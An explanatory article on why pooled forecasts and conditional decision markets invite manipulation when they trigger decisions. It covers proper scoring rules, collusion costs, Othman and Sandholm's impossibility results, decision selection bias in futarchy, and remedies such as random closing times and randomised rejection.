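# Manipulation incentives when pooled forecasts trigger policy or investment decisions

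## How a forecast comes to decide an action

Many organisations ask a group of people how likely an event is, combine the answers into one number, and use that number to decide what to do. This pooled forecast can be an average of estimates, the result of a vote or a market price. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, explain how a price can serve as a forecast. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens and nothing otherwise, observers can read a trading price of $0.30 as a 30% chance. Some organisations treat the forecast as one consideration among several. Others commit in advance to a trigger, a rule that they will act if the forecast crosses a stated level. Anyone who contributes to the forecast can then influence whether the organisation acts.

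In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a small-town mayor must decide whether to hold a civic ceremony in the park or in a private banquet hall. He asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and rents the hall if her forecast is above a threshold, the probability at which he would be equally happy with either place. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows how to find such a threshold, using a traveller who values a ride at 4 in any weather, and a walk at 10 on a clear day but only 2 in snow. If the chance of snow is p, the walk is worth 10 − 8p on average, which is below 4 when p is above 3/4. So she rides when the forecast is above 75% and walks otherwise.

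Both of these are decision rules, functions that turn forecasts into an action. Decision rules can be more complex than a single threshold. A decision maker might compare forecasts for several actions and choose the action with the best forecast, or assign each action a probability and pick one at random using those probabilities.

Boutilier then supposes that the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall and may get a small kickback if the ceremony takes place there. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 30% and the mayor's threshold is 40%. If she says 41%, her relative gets the booking. Whether she says it depends on how much the lie would cost her, which depends on how the mayor pays for accuracy.

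### Paying for accuracy

Weather forecasters had found ways to game their evaluations long before anyone wrote about forecasts that trigger decisions. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that a forecaster might end up "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He proposed a score that would prevent this. It is calculated by squaring the gap between each stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), adding the squares over the possible outcomes, and averaging over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Ten actual rain forecasts in the paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

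Brier counted both the rain column and the no-rain column, so his score ran from 0 to 2. The version now commonly used for yes-or-no events counts only one column and runs from 0 to 1.

A little algebra shows why the score works. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports r. With probability q it rains and her loss is (1 − r)²; with probability 1 − q it stays dry and her loss is r². Her expected loss is therefore

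q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

The first term on the right reflects how uncertain the weather is, and she can't change it. The second is the expected penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals q. (Wang and Yu give the penalty as 2(r − q)², because their quadratic rule, like Brier's original, counts both outcomes.) A payment formula is a proper scoring rule if reporting her true probability gives a forecaster the highest expected payment, and it is strictly proper if every other report gives her less. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, explain why strictness matters. Paying an expert $5 whatever she says is proper because she gains nothing by lying, but it also gives her no incentive to be accurate.

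The expected penalty for lying is the square of the gap between the probability the forecaster reports and the one they believe, so a small lie costs very little. If the mayor pays $1,000 for each unit of Brier score, reporting 41% instead of an honest 30% costs the weather forecaster an expected $12.10, which a $13 kickback would cover.

Paying many forecasters separately means paying several times for the same information. The economist Robin Hanson devised the market scoring rule to avoid this. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) describes a single current forecast that anyone may change. Whoever changes it collects the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaced, so each trader's net payment measures how much she improved on the previous forecast.

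Suppose a market puts the chance of rain at 50% and a trader believes it is 30%. If she moves the forecast to 30% and it stays dry, the Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and she earns 0.16. If it rains, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.49 and she pays 0.24. Given her belief, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, which is the square of the distance she moved the forecast. She cannot expect more by moving it anywhere else. The payments between successive traders cancel, so only the first and last forecasts affect the sponsor's total bill.

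Even when no decision depends on the forecasts, this guarantee covers only each forecast taken by itself. Chen and colleagues note that a trader who can trade more than once may profit by first misleading the others and then correcting them.

### Two ways a decision breaks the guarantee

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy, assuming that she cares only about her payment and that she is scored on the same question whatever she reports. Either assumption can fail when a decision depends on the forecast.

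The second assumption fails when people forecast the results of rival actions. Only the chosen action's result becomes known, so a forecaster who can sway the choice also influences which of her forecasts can be scored. If she knows a great deal about one action and has nothing to add on another, she has a reason to steer the decision towards the first, where her knowledge can earn her money. This happens in decision markets that cancel the bets on rejected options. The distortion comes entirely from the payment rule, and can arise even if she doesn't care which action is chosen.

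The weather forecaster faces a different temptation, which comes from having a stake in the decision, something she gains or loses from the action itself. The payment rule favours neither venue, because the mayor's choice of where to hold his ceremony does not affect whether it rains, and he can score her forecast in either case. Boutilier shows that a scoring rule which ignores the stake cannot in general prevent misreporting. The two literatures treat these temptations separately. Forecasters in the model of Chen and colleagues have no preference between actions, while Boutilier's forecaster has one but predicts an event that the action cannot affect. Real forecasters may well be tempted by both the payment rule and a stake in the action.

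Boutilier proposes a compensation rule for forecasters who have a stake in the decision. The mayor pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the chosen action is worth to her. If the kickback is $50, he deducts $50 whenever he books the hall. This cancels her gain from the booking and leaves her with only the score, so her best report is again the truthful one. She might refuse to forecast on these terms, so the mayor may have to pay her more.

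For this to work, the mayor has to know about the kickback. Boutilier shows that partial knowledge still limits what the forecaster can gain by lying. If the mayor knows the value of each action to her, in each kind of weather, to within a range of width δ, she gains at most 2δ, or at most δ if he always uses the same point in the range, such as the lower end. That is reassuring when the stakes are roughly public, such as a division's interest in its own budget. It helps much less when the forecaster has deliberately hidden her stake.

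The decision-maker could also keep his threshold secret, so that the forecaster has to guess how far to exaggerate. This weakens the temptation, but she will still shade her report if she is fairly confident where the threshold lies. An organisation that has publicly announced a trigger no longer has this option.

Boutilier observes that lying is most tempting when the honest forecast is already close to the threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between park and hall, so a wrong choice does him little harm. But this relies on the threshold being his true point of indifference. If a committee picked 20% because it was a round number, a small lie near the threshold could lead to a large mistake.

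### A panel of twenty

Averaging seems to protect against manipulation, since each person has only a small share in the result. Suppose all twenty members of a panel believe an event has an 18% chance. An action follows if their mean forecast reaches 20%, and the action does not affect the event. A sponsor pays each member by the Brier score, with a full unit worth $1,000. One member wants the action and knows what the others will forecast.

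For the mean to reach 20%, the twenty forecasts must add up to 400 percentage points. Her nineteen honest colleagues each report 18%, for a total of 342, so she must report 58%. That is 40 points above her belief, which adds an expected loss of 0.40² = 0.16, or $160. She therefore gains from misreporting if the action is worth more than $160 to her.

If five members collude, the fifteen honest forecasts add up to 270 points and the five need to supply another 130, or 26% each. Each lie is now 8 points, which brings a score penalty of 0.08² = 0.0064, or $6.40, so the five together pay $32.

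| Members who misreport | Report needed from each | Expected cost to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | $160 | $160 |
| 5 | 26% | $6.40 | $32 |
| 20 | 20% | $0.40 | $8 |

With k colluders, the total cost is $160 divided by k, and the cost to each is $160 divided by k². The total falls because the penalty grows with the square of the lie's size, so several small lies cost much less than one large one. Small lies are also harder to notice. A single forecast of 58% among nineteen of 18% would look suspicious, but if five colluders each reported 26%, their forecasts could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

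Even when only one forecaster lies, the sponsor cannot reliably detect it from her score, because a single forecast does not show whether she lied or was sincerely optimistic. She believes the event has an 18% chance of happening. If it happens, her 58% forecast earns her $496 more than her colleagues earn with 18%. If it doesn't, she earns $304 less. The $160 loss is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

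The sponsor could try to deter manipulation by paying more for accuracy. If the action is worth $5,000 to anyone who favours it, deterring a lone liar takes a rate of $31,250 per unit of score. The sponsor would have to offer that rate to every panel member, since it does not know which of them has the stake. Deterring five colluders with $5,000 each at stake takes $781,250 per unit. A bigger panel makes it harder for one person to trigger the action. With these beliefs and this trigger, a lone member of a panel of 42 or more would have to report over 100% to raise the pooled forecast to 20%. Two members of a panel of fifty could still raise it to 20% by reporting 68% each.

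The median is harder for a minority to shift than the mean. It would stay at 18% until ten of the twenty forecasters joined in. But those ten would need to report only 22% each, at a total cost of $16. The median therefore protects against small factions but hardly at all against an interest that many forecasters share.

Under a market scoring rule, the last trader sets the whole forecast, with no honest colleagues' forecasts to dilute hers. Moving the price from 18% to 20% costs her 0.02² of a unit, which is 40 cents at the panel's rate. Even if the sponsor put all twenty members' payments into the one market, at $20,000 per unit, the lie would cost $8. The market's protection therefore has to come from other traders, who see a price they think is wrong and expect to earn money by moving it back.

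### Moving the forecast and moving the event

Price manipulation is trading to push a forecast away from one's own belief in order to influence people who act on it. The weather forecaster who reports 41% does the same thing without a market. In the model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), other traders only partly correct such a push. They bet against a price that seems too high, but more slowly as it nears its old level, and some of them may have taken the manipulated price as information and revised their beliefs. A market should be harder to manipulate when it has more traders and they rely less on the price for information. An incomplete correction might hardly matter to someone who reads the forecast for general guidance, but with a trigger at 20%, a price that settles at 20.5% when it should be 18% sets off the action.

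Manipulators can also trade with more money than before. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that newer platforms let eligible traders hold positions that sometimes reach millions of dollars, which weakens the old assumption that any one trader is too small to hold a price away from its proper level.

Outcome manipulation means interfering with the event instead of the forecast. In the mayor's town, someone could bet on rain and then pour water into the official rain gauge. An outcome manipulator can profit from the bet itself, even if nobody acts on the forecast, whereas a price manipulator expects to lose money on her trades and recover it from the action that the forecast triggers.

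Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, observe that the people with the best information are often the ones who can change the result, such as a congressional staffer who trades on a vote. In their model, two people, Alice and Bob, each cast a vote that determines half of what a contract pays. Before they vote, Alice trades in a market that uses a scoring rule and opens at 50%, and Bob trades after her if he turns up. Once Alice has pushed the price above 50%, her best vote is yes, whatever she privately knows. If Bob is likely enough to trade, she stops at 75% (under the quadratic rule), the highest price at which he still does as well by joining her as by voting against her. He then moves the price to 100% and also votes yes, and they share the sponsor's money. Alice can also do the reverse, stopping at 25% so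 that both vote no. An observer can therefore learn from her price only which way she thought Bob's information leaned. In one worked example, they collude this way unless the chance that Bob stays away is above about 95%.

In April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering with a weather device at Charles de Gaulle Airport, according to Allyn (2026), in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*, but tampering had not been confirmed. A trader on the prediction market site Polymarket had made thousands of dollars from an unusual jump in the temperature. The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike*, citing Bloomberg, put one account's profit at $21,000 and said that the readings had spiked on two evenings, with more than twice the usual money in the market.

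When a bet is on an asset's price, bettors can also change the outcome by trading the asset. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examines very short-term contracts on whether an asset will end above or below a given level. A trader who holds such a contract can buy or sell the asset just before settlement to push its price across that level, which takes money from other bettors and makes the asset's price less informative. Polymarket later began settling these contracts on an average price over a period, so that a last-moment push has less effect, and the paper finds that the change sharply reduces manipulation.

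## Solar or wind: a market that cancels bets on the rejected option

A company has money for one energy project and must choose between solar and wind. Engineers, suppliers and local officials each know something about how the projects would turn out, and the company wants to pool what they know. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed doing this with a decision market. The company opens one market on whether solar would make a profit and another on whether wind would. When trading ends, it builds the project whose market has the higher price.

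Since the company will see only the chosen project's result, Hanson proposed cancelling the bets on the rejected project and returning the money. Suppose a trader pays $0.40 for a contract that pays $1 if the wind project makes a profit. She ends up with $1 or nothing if the company builds wind, and gets her $0.40 back if it builds solar. Markets like these are called conditional markets, and the one the company cancels is called the voided branch.

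Because of the refund, the price can serve as a forecast of how wind would do if the company chose it. Let a be the chance that the company builds wind, and p the chance that wind then makes a profit. Someone who buys the contract at price x expects to gain a(p − x). That is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above it, however large or small a is, so people have a reason to trade until the price reaches p. *Policy Markets*, an early explanation of the idea, applies it to an election. Bets on war that are called off if Clinton loses give the odds of war under Clinton, and bets that are called off if he wins give the odds under someone else. (Whether a gap between two such prices means that the choice causes the difference is a separate problem.)

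The formula treats *a* as fixed, but in a decision market it depends on the prices, so a trader can change it by trading. Chen and colleagues point out that Hanson did not analyse the incentives this creates when he proposed the mechanism.

### Running down the better project

In Chen and colleagues' example, the current forecasts put solar's chance of making a profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. She doesn't care which project the company builds. The company's quadratic scoring rule counts both outcomes, profit and no profit, so changing a forecast to match her belief earns her, on average, twice the square of the change.

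Suppose she is honest. She lowers solar to 1/3 and leaves wind at 2/5, and her information stops the company from building the wrong project. The company builds wind and cancels the solar market. She earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast.

Now suppose she lowers solar to 1/3 and also claims that wind has no chance of a profit. The company builds solar and cancels the wind market, so she loses nothing on her false forecast. Her correction to solar now counts, and she expects to earn 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 of a unit, or $200 if the company pays $900 per unit. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40% to 33%.

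The results will not expose her. The company can check only her solar forecast, and that one was honest.

Under this payment rule, the last trader does best by steering the company towards whichever project had the most mistaken forecast, whether it was too high or too low. Here she wants solar built because she has discovered that it is worse than everyone thought. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example where the forecast is too low. A manager must hire one of two software developers. The market gives one an 80% chance of finishing a project on time and the other a 60% chance. An expert agrees about the stronger candidate but thinks the weaker one's chance is 70%. If she pushes the market's forecast for the stronger candidate below 70%, the manager hires the weaker one, and she is rewarded for correcting the weaker one's forecast by ten points.

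Her reward does not depend on how much damage she does. Suppose the market's forecast is 90% for wind, which is correct, and 1% for solar, which she believes should be 2%. Correcting the solar forecast is worth 2 × 0.01² of a unit to her, or 18 cents at the same rate. To collect it, she must push the wind forecast below 2%, and the company then gives up a project that would probably succeed for one that would almost certainly fail.

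### If someone trades after her

All of this assumes that she trades last. Suppose instead that someone who shares her real view of both projects may trade after her. If he moves wind back up to 2/5, the company builds wind, cancels the solar market and scores her wind forecast, so she loses money on the lie.

How much she loses depends on how far she pushed the forecast, and she never needed to claim that wind was hopeless. Once solar stands at 1/3, any wind forecast below 1/3 gets solar built. At $900 per unit, her position looks like this:

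| Her forecast for wind | Expected gain if it stands | Expected loss if someone corrects it | Chance of its standing at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $288 | 59% |
| 20% | $200 | $72 | 26% |
| Just under 33⅓% | $200 | $8 | 4% |

With the smallest lie, she profits on average as long as there is more than a 4% chance that nobody corrects her. The trader who corrects her expects to earn exactly what she loses, so he has $8 to gain from correcting a lie that is worth $200 to her. He might well not bother, or he might wonder whether she knows something about wind that he doesn't. So a later trader protects the company from this kind of lie only if he is almost certain to correct it.

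### Talking up the worse option

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, found that a trader's lie can go uncorrected even when well-informed people trade afterwards. Their traders use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. A market scoring rule can also work this way, and Wang and Pfeiffer later studied how to build decision markets from tradable contracts.

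In one example, option A has a price of $0.80 and a true 80% chance of success. Option B has a price of $0.20, but its true chance is 75%. An honest trader would buy B until its price reached $0.75. The decision maker would still choose A because its price was higher, so the trader's bets on B would be canceled and she would get her money back without making a profit.

She does better by buying until B's price is just above $0.80. Suppose the price rises by $0.10 for each tenth of a contract she buys. Moving it from $0.20 to $0.80 then takes 0.6 of a contract at an average price of $0.50, which costs her $0.30. The decision maker then chooses B, and her holding is worth 0.6 × $0.75 = $0.45 on average. She gains about $0.15, and the decision maker gets a 75% chance of success instead of 80%.

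She lost only about an eighth of a cent by overpaying for what she bought between $0.75 and $0.80, and she has left prices that nobody can profit from correcting. If a later trader sells B down to $0.75, A becomes the choice again and the decision maker cancels his sale. A's price is already right, so he can't make money there either. He could earn an eighth of a cent by pushing A below $0.75 at the same time, so that B stays the choice at its correct price. A would then be too cheap, and a third trader could profit by raising it again and restoring the right decision. But the profits along this chain are fractions of a cent, compared with the 15 cents that started it.

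Someone who wanted the decision maker to choose well could undo the lie by selling B, and this would cost him nothing because bets on B are cancelled if B is rejected. The liar would get a refund too, so she could buy B again. The outcome then depends on which of them is still trading when the market closes.

### Why a different payment formula does not help

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make complete honesty strictly the best strategy when the decision maker always takes the action with the highest forecast.

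Suppose Ann and Bea both give wind a 40% chance, but Ann gives solar 30% and Bea gives it 20%. The company will build wind whichever set of forecasts it receives, so it will never learn how solar would have done. Because Ann and Bea agree about wind, they agree on how much each set of forecasts would earn on average. If Ann expects to earn more by submitting her own forecasts than by submitting Bea's, then Bea also expects to earn more by submitting Ann's, and honesty is not Bea's best policy. No payment formula can therefore make honesty strictly best for both of them, even one that takes the solar forecast into account.

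Chen and colleagues showed in their earlier paper that the same reasoning applies to any decision rule that sometimes gives an action no chance of being taken. A company that tossed a coin between the best two of its three options would still never test the third. The proof does not apply to rules with full support, which always give every action some chance, but these rules require the company to sometimes knowingly take a worse action.

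This result alone is not very alarming, since the company still builds wind if Bea says 25% for solar when she believes 20%. Othman and Sandholm also found payment rules that lead a single expert to reveal the best action. But they proved that in a market, a trader can always find herself in a position where she gains by exaggerating the prospects of an inferior action.

To see why, consider any market maker that runs a separate market for each action and raises the price smoothly as people buy. Suppose A has the highest price and that price is correct, while B's price is far too low and its true chance is only a little worse than A's. A trader who buys B until its price overtakes A's makes money on everything she buys below B's true value and loses money on the rest. As B's true value gets closer to A's, her loss shrinks towards zero but her profit does not shrink, so her profit exceeds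 her loss once the two values are close enough. This is true for any such market maker, so the designer can change only how close B has to be for this manipulation to be profitable.

### How bad the chosen option can be

The trader in this position profits whenever B's true chance of success is higher than the average price she pays to push B above A, so market makers can be compared by that average price. If A stands at 80 cents and she would pay an average of 50 cents to lift B above it, she will promote any B with a better than 50% chance, and the decision maker can lose up to 30 percentage points in the chance of success.

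When the price rises steadily, the average is halfway between B's starting price and A's price. The decision maker can lose the most, almost 50 points, when B starts near zero and A is near certainty.

When Hanson's logarithmic rule is run as a market maker, raising a price from 1 cent to 2 cents takes about as many contracts as raising it from 2 cents to 4. The closer to zero B starts, the more contracts the trader buys for almost nothing, so her average price can fall arbitrarily close to zero. From a given opening price, the rule caps how much the company can lose to traders, but it gives no useful guarantee about the quality of the decision. Opening both markets at 50% would not fully solve the problem, because a badly informed trader could drive one price down before a well-informed one arrived.

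Othman and Sandholm designed alternative pricing rules to limit the damage. To do this, a market maker must sell few contracts at low prices and most at high prices. Suppose the number of contracts it sells within each small step in price grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 10-cent rise. The table shows the average price a trader pays under each rule to lift B to 80 cents. That average is also the lowest true chance of success at which the lie breaks even.

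| B's starting price | Steady rise | Logarithmic rule | Steep rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 50.0 cents | 50.0 cents | 70.1 cents |
| 1 cent | 40.5 cents | 26.7 cents | 70.0 cents |
| 0.01 cents | 40.0 cents | 15.2 cents | 70.0 cents |

Under the steep rule, a trader never gains by lifting an option that is more than 10 points worse than the best one. A steeper rule would lower this limit. For example, if the number of contracts grew by the same factor every 5 cents, the limit would be 5 points.

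This protection leaves traders with little reason to correct low forecasts. Under the 10-cent version, someone who raises a forecast from 80% to a correct 90% earns about 1,100 times as much as someone who raises one from 10% to a correct 20%. That hardly matters if the company has a good option. But if it is choosing among several options that are all unlikely to succeed, it will have to pay far more in total to get anyone to study them.

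The limit also applies only to traders who talk up the worse option, and the last trader in the solar example talks down the better one. She loses no money by doing this under any pricing rule, because the company cancels the market in which she lied.

### An experiment with urns

The theory assumes that traders notice these opportunities and take them. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people do, using workers recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The experiment had two urns of 100 balls, each containing either 32 or 68 black balls. A computer played the decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball. Participants traded in two markets, one for each urn, on the chance of drawing a black ball from that urn.

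The researchers made manipulation easy. Participants knew exactly what was in both urns, and the trading screen showed them the expected payout in each market. They also had to pass a test on the rules, which nearly half of the candidates failed. In the first experiment each person traded alone, so nobody else could correct a false price. Manipulation paid about five times as much as honest trading on average.

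Some people did manipulate. In rounds where lying could be profitable, the errors in the two prices added up to about 6 points more when the computer chose the urn with the higher price than when it drew from both urns, which left no decision to influence. There was no such difference in rounds where lying could not be profitable. Over all rounds, the higher price pointed to the wrong urn 21.8% of the time when prices determined the choice, 21.5% when they only influenced the odds in a lottery between the urns, and 17.4% when the computer drew from both.

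The effect is small for such a large incentive. Teschner and colleagues suggest that most investors have a deeply ingrained habit of pushing a price towards what they believe, and admit that they felt tempted to trade honestly in their own practice runs. But even when participants had no reason to lie and knew what was in the urns, they left the higher price on the wrong one about one time in six. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled trader would do with more at stake than the $2.49 that participants earned on average.

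The second experiment put people in pairs, with the same information and a time limit. Teschner and colleagues found no sign of manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it, but their data can't support so firm a conclusion. Pricing errors were almost the same in the group whose prices determined the choice as in the group for whom the computer chose at random. However, the margin of error was wide enough to allow an increase of about 9 points in the first group. The same comparison in the first experiment gives an increase of about 8, so the second experiment can't rule out as much manipulation as in the first.

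It also gave each trader an ideal opponent, who knew the contents of both urns and could recognise any false price at once. In the solar example, however, the last trader has information the others lack, so they may not be able to tell her lie about wind from real news.

A market can at least hide its closing time, so that traders don't know whether their trade will be the last. The American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes, froze trading once a month and awarded prizes based on the prices at that moment. According to Teschner and colleagues, it found in its first month that traders were manipulating prices just before the deadline, and it switched to an unannounced, random closing time on the final day. Its markets were not conditional, but a decision market could do the same. That would discourage a trader from claiming that wind has no chance, because she needs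 a 59% chance that her claim will still stand at the close. It would do much less to discourage a forecast just under 33⅓%, which needs only a 4% chance of standing.

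## Dismissing an executive or rescuing a bank: what a forecast means when a decision follows it

Conditional prices can mislead a board even if every trader is honest. Robin Hanson once planned to open markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million (Open Philanthropy, 2014). If a company's shares traded higher in the market where the executive leaves than in the one where he stays, the board would seem to have a reason to dismiss him.

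At a hypothetical company, dismissing the executive would always add $10 to the share price. Traders think the company is equally likely to be sound or in trouble. The board sees the accounts first and will dismiss the executive only if the company is in trouble.

| | Sound company | Troubled company | Average of the two | Conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board keeps him | $100 | $50 | $75 | $100 |
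| Board dismisses him | $110 | $60 | $85 | $60 |

Bets on what happens after a dismissal count only if the company is in trouble, so traders are right to pay $60. Anyone who paid $85 would lose $25 whenever the bet counted. But a board that took these prices as advice would conclude that dismissal costs shareholders $40, when it actually gains them $10.

Hanson names this error in *Decision Selection Bias*. It arises when the choice of action reveals something about the outcome. He had been discussing it in talks since 1999. His slides for *Conditional Markets* list dismissing a chief executive among the decisions that such markets could inform.

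Statisticians distinguish P(A | B), the chance of A when B happens, from P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. A conditional market estimates the first, but a decision maker needs the second. The blogger Dynomight illustrates the difference with research on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as those with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk only a little, if at all.

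### Letting the market decide

The board caused the problem in this example by acting on information that the traders lacked. An obvious remedy is to commit the board to whichever action has the better price.

Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagined a US election in which voters want to know whether Clinton or Bush is less likely to bring on a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely scenarios, and an attack occurs in two of them whoever is president. Clinton would win in three scenarios and Bush in the other four, with one attack in each group. Conditional prices would therefore show a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, although the choice makes no difference. The prices differ because Bush is more likely to win if the North Korean leader falls from power, and in that case there is no attack. Anders_H argued that an absolute commitment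 to let the market choose the president would solve this problem in theory, because only the prices could then affect who won.

In June 2025 Dynomight argued that this remedy fails because traders who know that prices will determine the decision still have to consider what other traders might find out. Dynomight was criticizing futarchy, Hanson's proposal to govern by adopting whatever policies decision markets predict will raise an agreed measure of welfare.

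A coin lands heads either 20% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, so its overall chance of heads is 40%. Someone offers a contract that pays $1 on heads, but will first have the coin scanned and will cancel the bet with a refund unless the scan shows that heads is more likely than tails. The contract is worth $0.60, because the bet only goes ahead with the 60% coin. A market full of well-informed traders works like a less accurate scanner. If it will probably reject the 20% coin, a buyer can pay more than $0.40 without expecting to lose money.

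This can put two options in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price at the close and cancel the bets on the other. If traders expect to learn the truth about B before then, they will pay almost $1 for it today. If B turns out to always land tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. So B trades far above A, even though A is more likely to land heads.

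Dynomight also proved that no payment formula can fix this. The argument is much like Othman and Sandholm's about the solar project that never gets built. If traders disagree only about the cases in which the market cancels the bet, they expect the same payment, so they bid the same amount.

A commenter objected that the refund protects only people whose own bids do not decide whether the flip happens. Suppose the 40% coin will be flipped if its market price ends above $0.50. Bidding $0.45 is safe, because the flip will go ahead only if somebody else finds good news. A trader who pushes the price to $0.51 on her own pays $0.51 for a flip worth $0.40. Unlikely options would then be overpriced, but the option with the highest price could still be the best one. The objection is a good one when no more news is coming, but it does not solve the problem in the two-coin market, where traders who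 push B to the top still expect to learn the truth before the flip.

### News between the price and the decision

Hanson at first replied to Dynomight that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of probability, but he took no position on which kind decisions require. This defence is weak because even if the board in the example used the same conditional prices as the traders, it would still keep an executive it ought to dismiss.

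Hanson gives a better answer later, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, where he traces the bias to decisions made after traders set a price and news then arrives. If no news can arrive between the price and the decision, the decision reveals nothing the price did not already include.

An experiment supports him on this point. Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin example as a real market and arranged for coin B's type to be revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders at first bid B well above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but after the reveal, the closing prices correctly reflected each coin's chance of landing heads.

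Dynomight then described a market in which the bias would last to the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading stops and an equal chance that someone reveals what B is, so trading stops first half the time. Out of 100 bets on B, 59 will win, 20.5 will lose because trading stopped before anyone knew that B was the bad coin, and 20.5 will be refunded because the news came first. Leaving out the refunds, 59 of 79.5 bets win, so a fair price for B is about 74 cents. If trading stops before the news, the market picks B. Here that lowers the decision maker's chance of success by only one percentage point, but under the same rules traders would price B above A as long as they gave it more than a 43% chance of being the good coin, so the loss could be up to 17 points.

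Hanson accepts the example and recommends avoiding such arrangements. He says the organisation should announce when it will decide and measure prices over a short, known period just before then. If it doesn't know when it will have to decide, it can open a new market each time it might have to, with waiting as an extra option. In the coin example, waiting for the truth about B gives a 59% chance of a certain win and a 41% chance of falling back on coin A, for an 83.6% chance of winning overall. That is better than flipping either coin now, and a market that included waiting as an option could show this. The drawback is that the organisation needs traders for a series of markets instead of just one.

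This advice conflicts with the American Civics Exchange's remedy for last-minute manipulation, which was to close the market at a random, unannounced time. Traders who don't know when the market will close have to allow for news that may arrive before it does. Choosing a random time within a single afternoon probably does little harm, since not much news arrives in an afternoon, but choosing one within a whole month could do a lot of harm.

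Hanson also wants people with inside knowledge to trade, but they may have no reason to if the board keeps the decision for itself. A director who knows that the company is in trouble can see that $100 is far too high a price for its shares if the executive stays. She also knows that the board is about to dismiss him, which will cancel every bet in that market, so she earns nothing by correcting the price. If the market makes the decision, she does have a reason to trade. Prices would start at $85 with a dismissal and $75 without one. She could sell both down to their true values of $60 and $50, and profit on the first when the dismissal goes ahead.

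### Rejecting proposals at random

When some hidden information is bound to influence the decision, Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He prefers this to adopting changes at random, which he expects to be much more expensive.

At the company in the example, the board would keep the executive in 5% of the cases where it had meant to dismiss him. The companies that keep their executives would then include a few troubled ones. There are so few of them that the price conditional on keeping the executive would fall only from $100 to about $97.60, and dismissal would still appear disastrous.

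A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would need to be conditional on the random draw, and they would. A contract that counts only when the draw has saved the executive from dismissal is a bet on a troubled company that kept him, and is worth $50. The price after a dismissal is $60, so comparing the two correctly gives a $10 gain from dismissing him.

Even then, the comparison covers only changes that the organisation was about to make, so it can expose a harmful change before it goes through but cannot identify a good one that the organisation was going to turn down. The incentive to trade is also weak. Half of the companies are in trouble and the lottery saves 5% of their executives, so the new contract counts in one case in forty. A trader who finds a $10 error in its price can expect to earn 25 cents for correcting it, and has to leave her money in the market until the draw.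 The theory of decisions made partly by lottery deals with how to make up for this weak incentive.

### A belief that keeps itself going

A critic of futarchy published a rejoinder in January 2026, claiming that a market can produce the bias without any outside information. The main example is a proposal to build an enormous bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that the market approves such projects only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy and pay more for contracts that take effect only if the bull is approved, even though building it would waste money.

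Suppose, for example, that national welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, and that the bull reduces it by 2 in either case. Given the traders' belief, contracts conditional on rejection trade at 50. In good times, contracts conditional on approval are worth 98, so the market approves the bull. In bad times they are worth 48, so the market rejects it. The belief turns out to be correct, and nobody who acted on it loses money. The same reasoning can lead the market to reject a useful policy. If traders see an economic stimulus as a sign of an approaching crisis, they will lower the price of contracts conditional on its approval.

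The critic's claim that nobody can profit by correcting such a belief is true of a small trader, but not of one with enough money to push the price above 98. A small trader may know that times are good and that welfare would be 100 without the bull, but if she buys a few rejection contracts at 50, the market will still approve the bull and return her money. If a large trader buys enough to push the price above 98, and it rises steadily, she pays about 74 on average, the market rejects the bull, and her contracts are worth 100. The belief survives only if nobody has both the money and the confidence to do this. Confidence may be scarcer, since a trader who isn't sure that times are good has to wonder whether the people selling to her know that times are bad.

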